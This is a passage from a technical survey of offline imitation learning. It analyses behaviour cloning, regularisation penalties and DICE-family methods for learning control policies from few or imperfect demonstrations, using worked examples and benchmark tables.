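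The published proof has a gap when transitions are random. It compares the immediate gain with the effect on a single later step, but the loss sums over all later steps. Suppose that in a three-step task the expert's first action leads to the recorded second state with probability 0.1, while another action always leads there. From that state the policy can follow the recording to the end, but from any other state it can never return to the recording. Copying the expert then gives an expected loss of $0+1.8+1.8=3.6$, while starting with the other action gives $2+0+0=2$. The theorem holds when transitions are deterministic, because the recorded action then always leads to the recorded next state. Even when transitions are random, an offline learner couldn't exploit the exception, since its one recording doesn't show where the other action leads.

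Li and colleagues conjecture that the reduction to BC extends to other adversarial methods. Neither theorem proves that ValueDICE with its usual settings returns the same neural network as BC. But the offline objective contains no information about unrecorded states for any discount factor, which is the stronger point.

### Weight decay and the length of training

If the offline objective amounts to BC, something else has to explain the difference in scores. Li and colleagues found that BC with one trajectory often performed well early in training and then got worse as training continued, which is a sign of overfitting. Their penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, adds the squared size of the weights to the BC loss:

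$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\lVert a-\mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

With this penalty, BC matched ValueDICE. ValueDICE already had its own penalty, orthogonal regularisation, which keeps the columns of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular to one another. ValueDICE performed poorly without that regularisation.

The original comparison had applied the same orthogonal penalty to BC, so a missing penalty can't be the full explanation. Li and colleagues point to a second difference. The original BC policy used the same hidden layers to predict both an average action and a spread around it, while theirs predicted only the average. The original version did very badly in their tests. One likely reason is that a network that already reproduces the recorded actions can keep raising their likelihood by shrinking the spread, which pushes the weights further without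 improving the actions.

Weight decay can help when a sensor reading is zero throughout the only recording. Training on that data doesn't change the weight on the reading, so without weight decay the weight keeps its random starting value and produces a random response as soon as the reading changes. Weight decay shrinks this weight towards zero, and the policy learns to ignore the sensor. That is an improvement if the sensor is irrelevant, but a serious mistake if it detects when the car leaves the road.

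Li and colleagues also let ValueDICE interact with the environment. With a complete trajectory, this made little difference to its learning curves, as one would expect if it was behaving like BC. Even with this interaction, ValueDICE failed on subsampled trajectories, while DAC, an older adversarial method, succeeded with the same data. Li and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem, because ValueDICE lacks a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value function that stabilises training in DAC.

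### Why complete MuJoCo runs are an easy test

Li and colleagues attribute BC's success to MuJoCo's nearly deterministic dynamics and similar starting positions. Their explanation rests on a result about finite tasks with fully deterministic transitions. In these tasks, BC reproduces the recording exactly if a run begins in a recorded starting state, so it can lose reward only on runs that begin in other states.

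With ten equally likely starting states, for example, the next run has a 90% chance of starting in an unrecorded state after one demonstration, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. Such a run loses at most $H$ points. For $N$ demonstrations, the general bound with deterministic transitions is of order $|\mathcal S|H/N$, which is smaller by a factor of $H$ than the bound for random transitions. Keeping only every twentieth step of the demonstrations removes this advantage, because the policy then meets unrecorded states even on the expert's own path.

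The MuJoCo tasks resemble the worst-case tasks of Rajaraman and colleagues in that a walking robot gets no further reward after it falls over. But they lack the random transitions that keep producing states missing from the expert's recordings.

The finite-state argument doesn't carry over directly to continuous states. Starting positions in MuJoCo vary slightly, so a new run is almost always in an unrecorded state from the first step, and a network's actions are never exactly right. The bound also becomes vacuous because $|\mathcal S|$ is infinite. Performance depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow, and determinism doesn't guarantee that they shrink, since Simchowitz and colleagues proved exponential growth in deterministic systems. The experiments show that BC with weight decay tolerates the deviations that arise in these tasks, but they don't establish that determinism is the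 reason.

### Limiting how sharply actions can change

A more direct way to control behaviour near the recorded states is to limit how fast the action changes with the state. A policy has Lipschitz constant $L$ if two states a distance $\delta$ apart never receive actions more than $L\delta$ apart. Suppose the learner's error in a recorded state is $e$, and the expert's own policy has Lipschitz constant $L_E$. At a distance $\delta$ from that state, the learner's error is at most

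$$e+(L+L_E)\,\delta.$$

With $e=0.01$ and $L$ and $L_E$ both at 0.5, the error is at most 0.11 at a distance of 0.1 and at most 1.01 at a distance of 1. A penalty can lower $L$ but not $L_E$, which depends on the expert. If the expert's actions change sharply between nearby states, a very smooth policy can't match them.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, control $L$ through the weights. For a network with ordinary activation functions, the product of the sizes of its weight matrices (measured by a suitable norm) is an upper limit on $L$, up to a fixed factor. Their method gives each layer an adjustable size limit $c_i$, rescales the weights to respect it, and adds the penalty

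$$\lambda\max\Big(\prod_i \mathrm{softplus}(c_i)-L_{\text{target}},\;0\Big),$$

where softplus is a smooth function that keeps each limit positive. Once the product is below the target, the penalty is zero, so training doesn't go on flattening the policy for no reason.

Wu and colleagues use the policy's Lipschitz constant $L$ to derive a robustness certificate. If sensor errors shift each observation by at most $\epsilon$, the policy's value falls by at most $\alpha L\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ depends on the reward and the discount factor. The certificate bounds the drop from the policy's own value under perfect observations, not the gap between the policy and the expert. A policy that always takes the same action has $L=0$, so its certified drop is zero even if it drives badly. The certificate also doesn't bound the damage from the policy's own mistakes, such as steering the car onto the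 verge, because that damage is already included in the policy's value under perfect observations.

The certificate is hard to use because of the factor $\alpha$. For a stochastic policy, $\alpha=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is 10,000, while the highest possible value is 100. For sensor errors of 0.1, the certificate is therefore informative only if $L$ is below 0.1. In the experiment with errors of that size, the network's target for $L$ was 10. For a deterministic policy, $\alpha$ also includes a constant that limits how much the distribution of next states changes with the action. No finite constant exists if the dynamics are deterministic, because under the theorem's measure two different next states count as completely different distributions, however close they are.

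The penalty did improve results under noise. The table shows average rewards with perfect observations and under the most damaging type of noise tested.

| Task | Noise level | BC, no noise | With Lipschitz penalty, no noise | BC, worst noise | With Lipschitz penalty, worst noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
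| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

In Hopper, the gain of about 200 points is small compared with a standard deviation of about 500. The gain in Humanoid is much clearer. Setting the limit too tight made the policy less accurate even without noise, while setting it too loose made the policy behave like ordinary BC.

These experiments provide little evidence about scarce data, because Wu and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories per task and trained on 70% of them. Without noise, plain BC showed no performance loss for the penalty to reduce. Wu and colleagues also chose the final version of each policy by its reward in test runs, which isn't possible in strictly offline learning.

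### Staying close to stored examples

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, build the restriction into the network instead of adding a penalty to its loss. They select a small set of recorded pairs, called memories, with a clustering method that spreads them across the data. For a state $s$ at distance $d$ from the nearest memory, whose recorded action is $a_m$, the policy's output is

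$$e^{-\lambda d}\,a_m+\big(1-e^{-\lambda d}\big)\,B\,\sigma(f_\theta(s)).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is an ordinary network, $\sigma$ maps its output to between $-1$ and 1, and $B$ is the largest possible action. At a memory, the policy returns the recorded action exactly, and the network's influence grows with distance from the memory. With $\lambda=0$, the policy always returns the action from the nearest memory, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches an unrestricted network.

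Suppose $B=\lambda=1$ and the nearest memory has a steering command of 0.5. At a distance of 0.1, the output must lie between about 0.36 and 0.55, whatever the network does. At a distance of 1, it can lie anywhere between $-0.45$ and 0.82. The network therefore cannot extrapolate wildly very close to the data, but the restriction weakens quickly with distance.

Sridhar and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most

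$$\min\Big\{H,\;H^2\,|\mathcal A|\,B\,\big(1-e^{-\lambda d_{\max}}\big)\Big\},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is a factor for the action space and $d_{\max}$ is the distance from the most isolated state to its nearest memory. The proof assumes that the expert's policy can itself be written in the same form. The learned policy and the expert then both lie in the same narrow band around the memories, so they can't be far apart.

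The bound's strength comes mostly from this assumption. If $H=100$ and $|\mathcal A|B=1$, the bound is below its trivial value of 100 only if $\lambda d_{\max}$ is less than about 0.01. The network can then contribute at most 1% of the action range anywhere, so the theorem in effect assumes that the expert's action is almost the same as the one at the nearest memory. A smaller $\lambda$ tightens the bound but makes the assumption less plausible.

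The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Sridhar and colleagues tested four tasks with a simulated robot hand, using 25 human demonstrations for each. In the pen-turning task, a simple network with memories scored 33% higher than the best method without them. In the hammer task, it scored 262, while the best method without memories scored $-11$. The best underlying architecture varied by task. A transformer did best at moving a ball, and diffusion policies did well at opening a door. Memories also helped with 5,000 demonstrations by a trained policy, so the benefit is not limited to small datasets.

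Performance peaked when memories made up 10% to 20% of the data, even though the theorem suggests using more, since adding memories can only reduce $d_{\max}$ and so tighten the bound. Beyond that range, the policy increasingly copied single recorded actions and lost the network's ability to interpolate. Randomly selected memories did significantly worse than those chosen by the clustering method.

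### A model of states inside the policy

Jarrett and colleagues tried to bring the expert's state distribution back into the objective without interaction. Their method, energy-based distribution matching (EDM), works with a discrete list of actions. In such tasks a network usually outputs a score $f_\theta(s,a)$ for each action, and the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{f_\theta(s,b)}}.$$

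Adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged. EDM uses this spare freedom to define a probability for the state itself,

$$p_\theta(s)=\frac1Z\sum_a e^{f_\theta(s,a)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding 5 to every score in a state makes it about 148 times as probable relative to the others. EDM then minimises the usual BC loss plus a second term:

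$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log p_\theta(s)\big].$$

Since $Z$ is hard to compute, the algorithm samples states from its own model. It raises the scores in recorded states and lowers them in the sampled ones.

Jarrett and colleagues tested EDM with 1 to 15 trajectories on balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm, landing a spacecraft and playing an Atari game. It matched or outperformed BC, ValueDICE and two other methods, and its advantage was largest with few trajectories. On hospital records with four possible combinations of treatments, it predicted the doctors' choices correctly 72.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for BC. These accuracies measure agreement with doctors on held-out records, not how patients would fare if the policy chose their treatment.

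Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, object that $p_\theta(s)$ may have nothing to do with the states the policy visits, because its formula contains no transition probabilities. In a task where every state leads only back to itself, a policy never leaves the state it starts in, but the scores can still make all states equally probable under $p_\theta$. Changing the spare number added to the scores changes $p_\theta$ completely without affecting which states the policy visits. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledged the problem with their notation in a blog post. They had already conceded in their original paper that EDM samples from a model of the states and not from real runs.

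The second objection is that EDM can move a policy away from the expert's even with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues give an example with two states, each with two actions. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the action scores, which are $0$ and $\theta$ in the first state and $0$ and $\theta/2$ in the second. The expert has $\theta=1$. At that value, the scores imply that the second state makes up about 42% of visits. If the environment produces a different proportion, the second term of the loss pulls $\theta$ away from 1.

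The effect can be large. If the expert spends all its time in the second state, EDM's loss is lowest at $\theta\approx-0.39$. The policy then chooses the second action there 45% of the time, compared with 62% for the expert. BC with the same data would recover the expert's policy exactly.

In this example, one parameter has to serve both purposes. A large network can often fit the state probabilities with the spare number alone and leave the policy intact, so the bias may be small in practice. But in that case the second term doesn't make the states the policy actually visits match the expert's. It probably helps by shaping the features the network learns, as Jarrett and colleagues suggest when they compare EDM to learning two tasks at once. Their BC baseline had no extra term, so the experiments don't show whether simple weight decay would have done as well.

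### The Markov balance equation

A more recent family of methods tries to exploit the order of the recorded steps. *Conditional Kernel Imitation Learning for Continuous State Environments* (2023) introduced the idea, and Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, developed it with neural networks. Both start from an equation that every expert recording obeys:

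$$P(s',a'\mid s,a)=\pi^E(a'\mid s')\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

The left side is the probability that the pair $(s,a)$ leads to the pair $(s',a')$ when the expert acts. The right side splits it into the environment's transition probability $T$ and the probability that the expert chooses $a'$ in the new state $s'$.

The 2024 method first estimates $P$ and $T$ from the recordings with normalising flows, which are networks that turn a simple probability distribution into a complicated one. It then trains the policy to minimise a weighted sum of the BC loss and the squared imbalance

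$$\big[\log\hat P(s',a'\mid s,a)-\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')-\log\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big]^2.$$

Agrawal and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms many others on simple control tasks and MuJoCo. They also note that it has practical advantages over ValueDICE because it doesn't train two networks against each other or use a discount factor.

The balance term contains less information about the dynamics than its form suggests, because dividing $P$ by $T$ cancels the transition probabilities and leaves the probability of the expert's action in the new state. If the estimates are $\hat P=0.12$ and $\hat T=0.2$, the term is zero when the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.6. If that state appears only once in the recordings, BC would push the probability towards 1. The balance term can therefore act as a regulariser by giving the policy softer targets, but only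 in recorded states.

The quality of these targets depends on two density estimates made from the same few recordings. When the dynamics are nearly deterministic, as in MuJoCo, $T$ puts almost all its probability on one next state, where the density is very high. Small errors in the two estimates then cancel only if both networks make the same errors.

*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also uses a balance equation, but to prepare a policy for changed dynamics, such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor. The method assumes an adversary that changes how often the expert would make each transition, within a set limit, to maximise the learner's error. The balance equation rules out frequencies that no real dynamics could produce. The solution gives more weight to recorded transitions where the learner's error is large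 or leads to large errors later.

This can help if the new dynamics send the expert through the same states in different proportions. It cannot help if the slippery floor leads to states that no recording contains, because a weight only changes how much a recorded transition counts. In *Towards Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal (2026) presents the balance equation as a new paradigm for the strictly offline setting, but in both of these uses the training signal comes from the expert's recorded states.

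### When the learner can interact

Regularisation can do more when the learner is able to gather data about its own behaviour. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study adversarial imitation, in which one part of the algorithm searches for a reward that separates the expert from the learner, and the other improves the policy under that reward. They penalise the squared size of the reward and also the policy's distance from a reference policy, which may come from BC. With $N$ expert trajectories and $K$ runs in the environment, they prove that the gap in this regularised objective is of order

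$$\frac1K+\frac1N,$$

if the strengths of the penalties stay fixed. The result holds even if the expert acts at random.

A one-dimensional calculation shows where the speed comes from. Suppose that sampling noise creates a false difference $\delta$ between the expert and the learner, and that the algorithm can choose a reward $r$ between $-1$ and 1 to exploit it. Without a penalty, it chooses $r=1$ or $r=-1$ and reports a gap of $|\delta|$. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}r^2$, the most it can report is

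$$\max_r\Big(\delta r-\frac{\alpha}{2}r^2\Big)=\frac{\delta^2}{2\alpha},$$

provided $|\delta|\le\alpha$. Noise from $N$ samples is typically of order $1/\sqrt N$, so its square is of order $1/N$. With 100 samples, $\delta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the false gap falls from 0.1 to 0.005.

The theorem does not guarantee the same rate for the ordinary imitation gap. The penalties change the objective, so the policy that optimises it may differ from the expert's, and weakening the penalties to reduce this bias makes the bound worse. Zhou and colleagues note that their result is therefore consistent with the slower rate that Foster and colleagues proved unavoidable for stochastic experts. The theorem also does not show that interaction is always necessary, because BC already achieves a rate of $1/N$ for a deterministic expert in a known policy class.

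Each of the $K$ runs shows which states the current policy reaches and what happens there. The penalties make better use of that information but don't replace it, and without any runs, the $1/K$ term leaves no guarantee.

### Choosing an action where nothing was recorded

Suppose a lane-keeping expert never strays more than 0.2 metres from the centre line, and always applies a steering command of $-0.5$ times the distance in metres. A learner must choose a command one metre from the line. Copying the nearest recorded action gives $-0.1$, while extending the expert's linear rule gives $-0.5$. A Lipschitz limit of 0.5 allows anything between $-0.5$ and 0.3, and a penalty on large weights favours a value closer to zero.

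All these answers fit the recordings. The strong correction is right if the expert would respond in proportion to the distance, and the gentle one is right if hard steering on a soft verge would spin the car. A penalty supplies a default without evidence about which case is real, so it helps if that default agrees with something true about the expert or the car. Close to the recorded states, we can often expect this agreement because many experts respond gradually. A metre away, the same smoothness permits very different actions.

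The strength of a penalty is also hard to set from the expert's recordings alone. Held-out demonstrations by the same expert cover the same narrow range of situations. They can show that a penalty is too strong for the policy to follow the expert, but not which of several well-fitting policies behaves best outside that range. Performance improved further when Sridhar and colleagues used 20 runs in the environment to choose the settings for their memories, because those runs supplied the missing evidence. A strictly offline learner would have to find that evidence in other recordings. For example, a recording of a novice driver drifting a metre off the centre line shows how the car responds there, even if the novice's steering is not worth copying.

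## Penalties that tie the policy to imperfect extra data

A novice's recordings show how the car responds in places where the expert never drove. They also contain some good actions, but these are not labelled. Plain BC on all the recordings would copy the drifting as well as the recoveries, so a learner needs a way to use the extra data without copying its mistakes.

*DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains the policy to match the expert's occupancy distribution, with a penalty that keeps it close to the distribution of the whole dataset. Several later methods modify this objective. DICE is short for distribution correction estimation, since these methods estimate how far to correct the frequencies in the data.

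### Turning two distances into a reward

Let $d^U$ be the occupancy distribution of the pooled data, expert and novice together. DemoDICE looks for the occupancy distribution $d$ that solves

$$\max_d\; -\mathrm{KL}(d\Vert d^E)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\Vert d^U),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Not every $d$ is possible. The car can be on the verge only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so every state $s$ has to satisfy the flow constraint

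$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\sim d}\big[T(s\mid\tilde s,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in $s$, $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting there, and $T$ is the transition probability.

Like ValueDICE's objective, this one contains averages over $d$, but the pooled data offer a different way to remove them. Since $\log(d/d^E)=\log(d/d^U)-\log(d^E/d^U)$, the objective becomes

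$$\mathbb{E}_{d}\big[r(s,a)\big]-(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(d\Vert d^U),\qquad r(s,a)=\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}.$$

The log ratio $r$ now serves as the reward. It is positive for pairs that are more common in the expert's behaviour than in the pool. A discriminator trained to tell expert samples from pooled ones estimates $r$. If it assigns a pair a 0.9 probability of coming from the expert, the density ratio is $0.9/0.1=9$ and the reward is about 2.2.

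To enforce the flow constraints, the method gives each state a multiplier $\nu(s)$, which behaves like a value function for the reward $r$. The advantage of an action compares its reward and the value of the next state with the value of the current one:

$$A_\nu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

For any fixed $\nu$, a formula gives the best ratio of $d$ to $d^U$. It is proportional to $e^{A_\nu/(1+\alpha)}$. Substituting this back leaves a problem in $\nu$ alone, which Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, write as

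$$\min_\nu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[\nu(s_0)]+(1+\alpha)\log\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\Big[e^{A_\nu(s,a)/(1+\alpha)}\Big].$$

Both averages use recorded data only. The last step is BC on the pooled data, with a weight on each sample:

$$\min_\pi\;-\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad w(s,a)=e^{A_\nu(s,a)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Thanks to the formula for the best ratio, DemoDICE doesn't have to train two networks against each other, as ValueDICE does.

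### How a novice's drive can teach recovery

Suppose half of the novice's recorded actions on the verge steer back into the lane and half continue towards the ditch. The expert was never on the verge, so the reward $r$ is equally low for both actions. But the advantage also includes the value of the next state, which is higher in the lane than in the ditch. If these values differ by 3, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.05$, steering back gets about 17 times the weight of continuing towards the ditch. A flexible policy then steers back 94% of the time, although no expert recording shows a recovery. With the same values and $\alpha=1$, the factor is only 4.4 and the policy steers back 82% of the time.

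The example depends on an imperfect discriminator. An exact density ratio would be zero on the verge, because a policy that matches the expert perfectly never goes there, and both weights would vanish. A trained discriminator gives every recorded pair a positive ratio, so the recoveries keep a little weight. That weight may be tiny compared with that of ordinary driving, in which case a network of limited size will use little of its capacity to fit the recoveries.

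### The price of a stronger penalty

If a task has only one decision, the flow constraints no longer matter and the best distribution has a simple form:

$$d(a)\;\propto\; d^E(a)^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}\;d^U(a)^{\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}}.$$

Suppose an expert choosing between a good and a bad action picks the good one 95% of the time, while the good action makes up 30% of the pooled data. DemoDICE then picks the good action about 93% of the time at $\alpha=0.1$ and 74% at $\alpha=1$. These figures assume perfect knowledge of both distributions, so the penalty alone causes the drop from 95%. The table also includes a case with a more reliable expert and poorer extra data.

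| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Wrong actions, expert right 95% and pool right 30% of the time | Wrong actions, expert right 99.9% and pool right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 5.9% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 26% | 12% |

Over 1,000 decisions, the reliable expert makes one mistake on average, while the policy makes 26 at $\alpha=0.5$. If the expert never took the wrong action, the exact solution would never take it either, at any penalty strength. But a discriminator trained on little data cannot establish that the expert's probability of taking that action is exactly zero.

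A stronger penalty also limits the damage from errors in the estimated ratio. If the discriminator overrates a bad sample by 3 on the log scale, the sample's weight is about 17 times too large at $\alpha=0.05$, but only 4.5 times too large at $\alpha=1$. Such errors are likely with one expert trajectory, which a large discriminator can memorise. A suitable strength therefore depends on how poor the extra data are and how accurate the discriminator is, and neither can be known precisely in the offline setting.

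### Penalising only large ratios

When the extra data are very poor, even the best policy incurs a large penalty for differing from them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, object that DemoDICE can remove this bias only by letting $\alpha$ approach zero, which they say risks leading the policy to actions outside the data. However, DemoDICE's weights apply only to recorded state-action pairs at any $\alpha$, and the objective retains one copy of $\mathrm{KL}(d\Vert d^U)$ even when $\alpha$ is zero. A small $\alpha$ makes the weights more uneven, so the policy depends on fewer samples.

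Their method, RelaxDICE, lets the ratio $u=d/d^U$ vary freely up to a bound $\beta$. It replaces the function $u\log u$ inside the KL divergence with

$$\tilde f_\beta(u)=\begin{cases}u\log u+C & \text{if } u\ge\beta,\\(\log\beta+1)(u-1) & \text{if } u<\beta,\end{cases}$$

where $C$ makes the two pieces meet. The ratios always average to one over the pooled data, so the straight-line piece adds up to zero when every ratio is below $\beta$. The penalty is then exactly zero. The policy still has to stay where there are data, but it no longer has to reproduce their frequencies.

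In the example with the 95% expert, the ratio of expert to pooled data is about 3.2 for the good action and 0.07 for the bad one. With the bound $\beta$ set to 3.2, RelaxDICE recovers the expert's 95% at any penalty strength. Setting $\beta$ too low does some harm, but less than the full penalty. With $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the policy chooses the good action about 92% of the time, compared with 74% for DemoDICE.

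RelaxDICE also has a formula for the weights. Differences in advantage count in full below the bound $\beta$ and are divided by $1+\alpha$ above it. If no ratio reaches the bound, $\alpha$ has no effect, and RelaxDICE has the same solution as DemoDICE with $\alpha=0$. RelaxDICE sets $\beta$ automatically from the largest ratios that the discriminator estimates, so few pairs should exceed it. This probably explains why RelaxDICE's performance hardly changed when Yu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 on eight datasets, while DemoDICE's fell sharply.

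The variant RelaxDICE-DRC first uses the estimated density ratio to correct the pooled data towards the expert, then keeps the policy within a bound of the corrected distribution. It needs a hand-chosen $\beta$.

For the MuJoCo tests, Yu and colleagues gave each method one labelled expert trajectory and a mixture of expert and random steps. The table shows the mixtures with the highest and lowest proportions of expert steps. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to the expert.

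| Task | Expert steps per 100 random steps | BC on the labelled trajectory | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE | RelaxDICE-DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 18 | 71 | 75 | 74 |
| Hopper | 5 | 18 | 35 | 39 | 40 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 1 | 59 | 59 | 67 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 9 | 99 | 93 | 99 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 9 | 40 | 26 | 50 |
| Ant | 20 | −8 | 78 | 92 | 89 |
| Ant | 5 | −8 | −5 | 43 | 41 |

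RelaxDICE outperformed DemoDICE in 20 of 22 settings, including two tasks with a simulated robot hand. The average improvement was over 30%, but this figure takes the better of the two new versions in each setting. Many of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. DemoDICE ran with $\alpha=0.05$, where the bias should be slight, judging by the one-decision example. The bias may have built up over long runs, or some other difference between the algorithms may have mattered.

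All the DICE methods did far better than BC in the richest mixtures. Some of this advantage may come from a weak BC baseline, since Li and colleagues brought BC close to the expert in MuJoCo with one complete trajectory and weight decay. The value function also appears to contribute, because BC weighted by the estimated density ratio alone scored below 3 in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. However, other forms of importance weighting do better.

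### Matching states without the expert's actions

An expert's actions are sometimes missing, as in a video, or useless to the learner because the expert has a different body. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, therefore compare only the states. Their method, SMODICE, minimises the right-hand side of the bound

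$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s)\Vert d^E(s)\big)\le\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\log\frac{d^U(s)}{d^E(s)}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\Vert d^U(s,a)\big),$$

where $d^U$ now describes the extra data alone. The reward becomes $\log(d^E(s)/d^U(s))$, and the value function and weighted BC follow much as before. The derivation assumes that the extra data contain every state the expert visits.

The two sides of the bound differ by the average divergence between the policy's actions and the recorded ones in the same states. Minimising the bound therefore pulls the policy towards the behaviour in the extra data, even though the aim is to match the expert's states. SMODICE gives an action more weight only if it leads to states that the expert favours, so two actions that lead to the same next states get equal weight and keep their recorded proportions. In the one-decision example, it would still choose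 the good action 30% of the time.

SMODICE also allows divergences other than KL. Under KL, weights grow exponentially with the advantage, which can make training unstable, while under the chi-squared divergence they grow only in proportion to it. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing between the two by watching the policy's training loss, which requires no test runs.

In four MuJoCo tasks, SMODICE learned from one expert trajectory without actions and an unlabelled mix of about a million random steps and up to 200 further expert trajectories. It came close to the expert in all four tasks and matched DemoDICE, which also had the expert's actions. In a simulated kitchen, SMODICE remained stable, while DemoDICE's performance collapsed early in training. SMODICE also learned to control a four-legged robot at expert level from the states of a robot with shorter front legs.

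Two hundred expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each contain 200,000 correct actions, so expert data are scarce in these tests only in that few of them are labelled. Much of the task is to find the hidden expert runs. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* uses mixtures that better separate a shortage of labels from a shortage of expert data. Its standard mixture has 200 hidden expert trajectories and its "few-expert" mixture has 30. Other datasets have none, so a method has to build good behaviour from mediocre or random runs.

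### An objective without the extra pull

Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, raise two objections to this family of methods. One is that a penalty such as DemoDICE's changes the goal, so the policy no longer aims to match the expert. OLLIE therefore sets $\alpha$ to zero in effect and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_d\Big[\log\frac{d^E}{d^U}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(d\Vert d^U),$$

which equals $-\mathrm{KL}(d\Vert d^E)$ exactly. The pooled data enter the calculation without moving its solution.

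The other objection is that random transitions bias the weights. The advantage $A_\nu$ averages over next states, but the algorithm exponentiates an estimate based on the single next state recorded at each step. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1, and everything else in the advantage cancels. The correct factor in the weight is $e^0=1$, but the average of $e^1$ and $e^{-1}$ is about 1.54. The algorithm therefore gives this action more weight than one whose outcome is always worth 0. A stronger penalty reduces the error, bringing the average down to about 1.13 at $\alpha=1$.

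OLLIE removes the bias with the identity

$$e^{A-1}=\max_{y>0}\;\big(A\,y-y\log y\big).$$

The advantage is no longer inside an exponential, so a single recorded next state gives an estimate that is correct on average. A second network learns $y(s,a)$, and the final BC step uses its output directly as the weight. The drawback is that the two networks must be trained against each other, which DemoDICE's formula avoids.

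Yue and colleagues combined 1,000 trajectories from weaker sources with one expert trajectory in MuJoCo, or ten for a simulated robot hand. OLLIE scored highest in 20 of 24 settings. The table shows its results with random data in MuJoCo and with human demonstrations in the hammer task.

| Task | Average score of the extra data | BC on expert data | BC on pooled data | Best other method | OLLIE |
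|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9 | −11 | 31 | 39 | 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 36 |
| Hopper | 1 | 18 | 7 | 78 | 71 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 5 | 0 | 57 | 60 |
| Hammer | 3 | 6 | 0 | 17 | 46 |

The random trajectories contain no hidden expert runs, so these results are better evidence than SMODICE's that poor data can help through the transitions it contains. They are less informative about the two objections, because the comparison leaves out DemoDICE, RelaxDICE and SMODICE, and because MuJoCo's transitions are almost deterministic, which makes the bias from random next states close to zero. Yu and colleagues had acknowledged the same bias in RelaxDICE and found that it did little harm on standard benchmarks.

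Other difficulties arise in optimisation. In *ODICE*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that DICE methods typically do much worse than the best methods that constrain only the choice of actions. They attribute this to how the value function $\nu$ is trained. The advantage contains $\nu$ at both the current state and the next one, so each update has two parts that can conflict. They remove the conflicting component of the update for the next state.

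*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026) criticises earlier methods for either adding a penalty that limits performance or assuming that the extra data cover everything necessary. Its method, ReDICE, uses a mixture of expert and imperfect data to keep the original goal of matching the expert without the coverage assumption. It outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and a real maritime navigation task, especially with little expert data. Dropping the assumption from the mathematics makes the objective well defined, but the learner still has no information about what happens in states that no recording contains.

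### Separate experts for safety and performance

Sometimes the expert data themselves come from people with different priorities. One driver is fast but takes risks, while another is safe but slow. If a method matches the fast driver and adds a penalty for differing from the cautious one, it becomes slow as well as safe. *DexDICE* avoids this by using the cautious driver's recordings only to decide which state-action pairs are acceptable:

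$$\min_d\;\mathrm{KL}(d\Vert d^P)\quad\text{such that } d \text{ is zero wherever } d^S \text{ is zero,}$$

where $d^P$ belongs to the high-performing expert and $d^S$ to the safe one. This goes further than RelaxDICE, because the frequencies in the safe data no longer matter at all.

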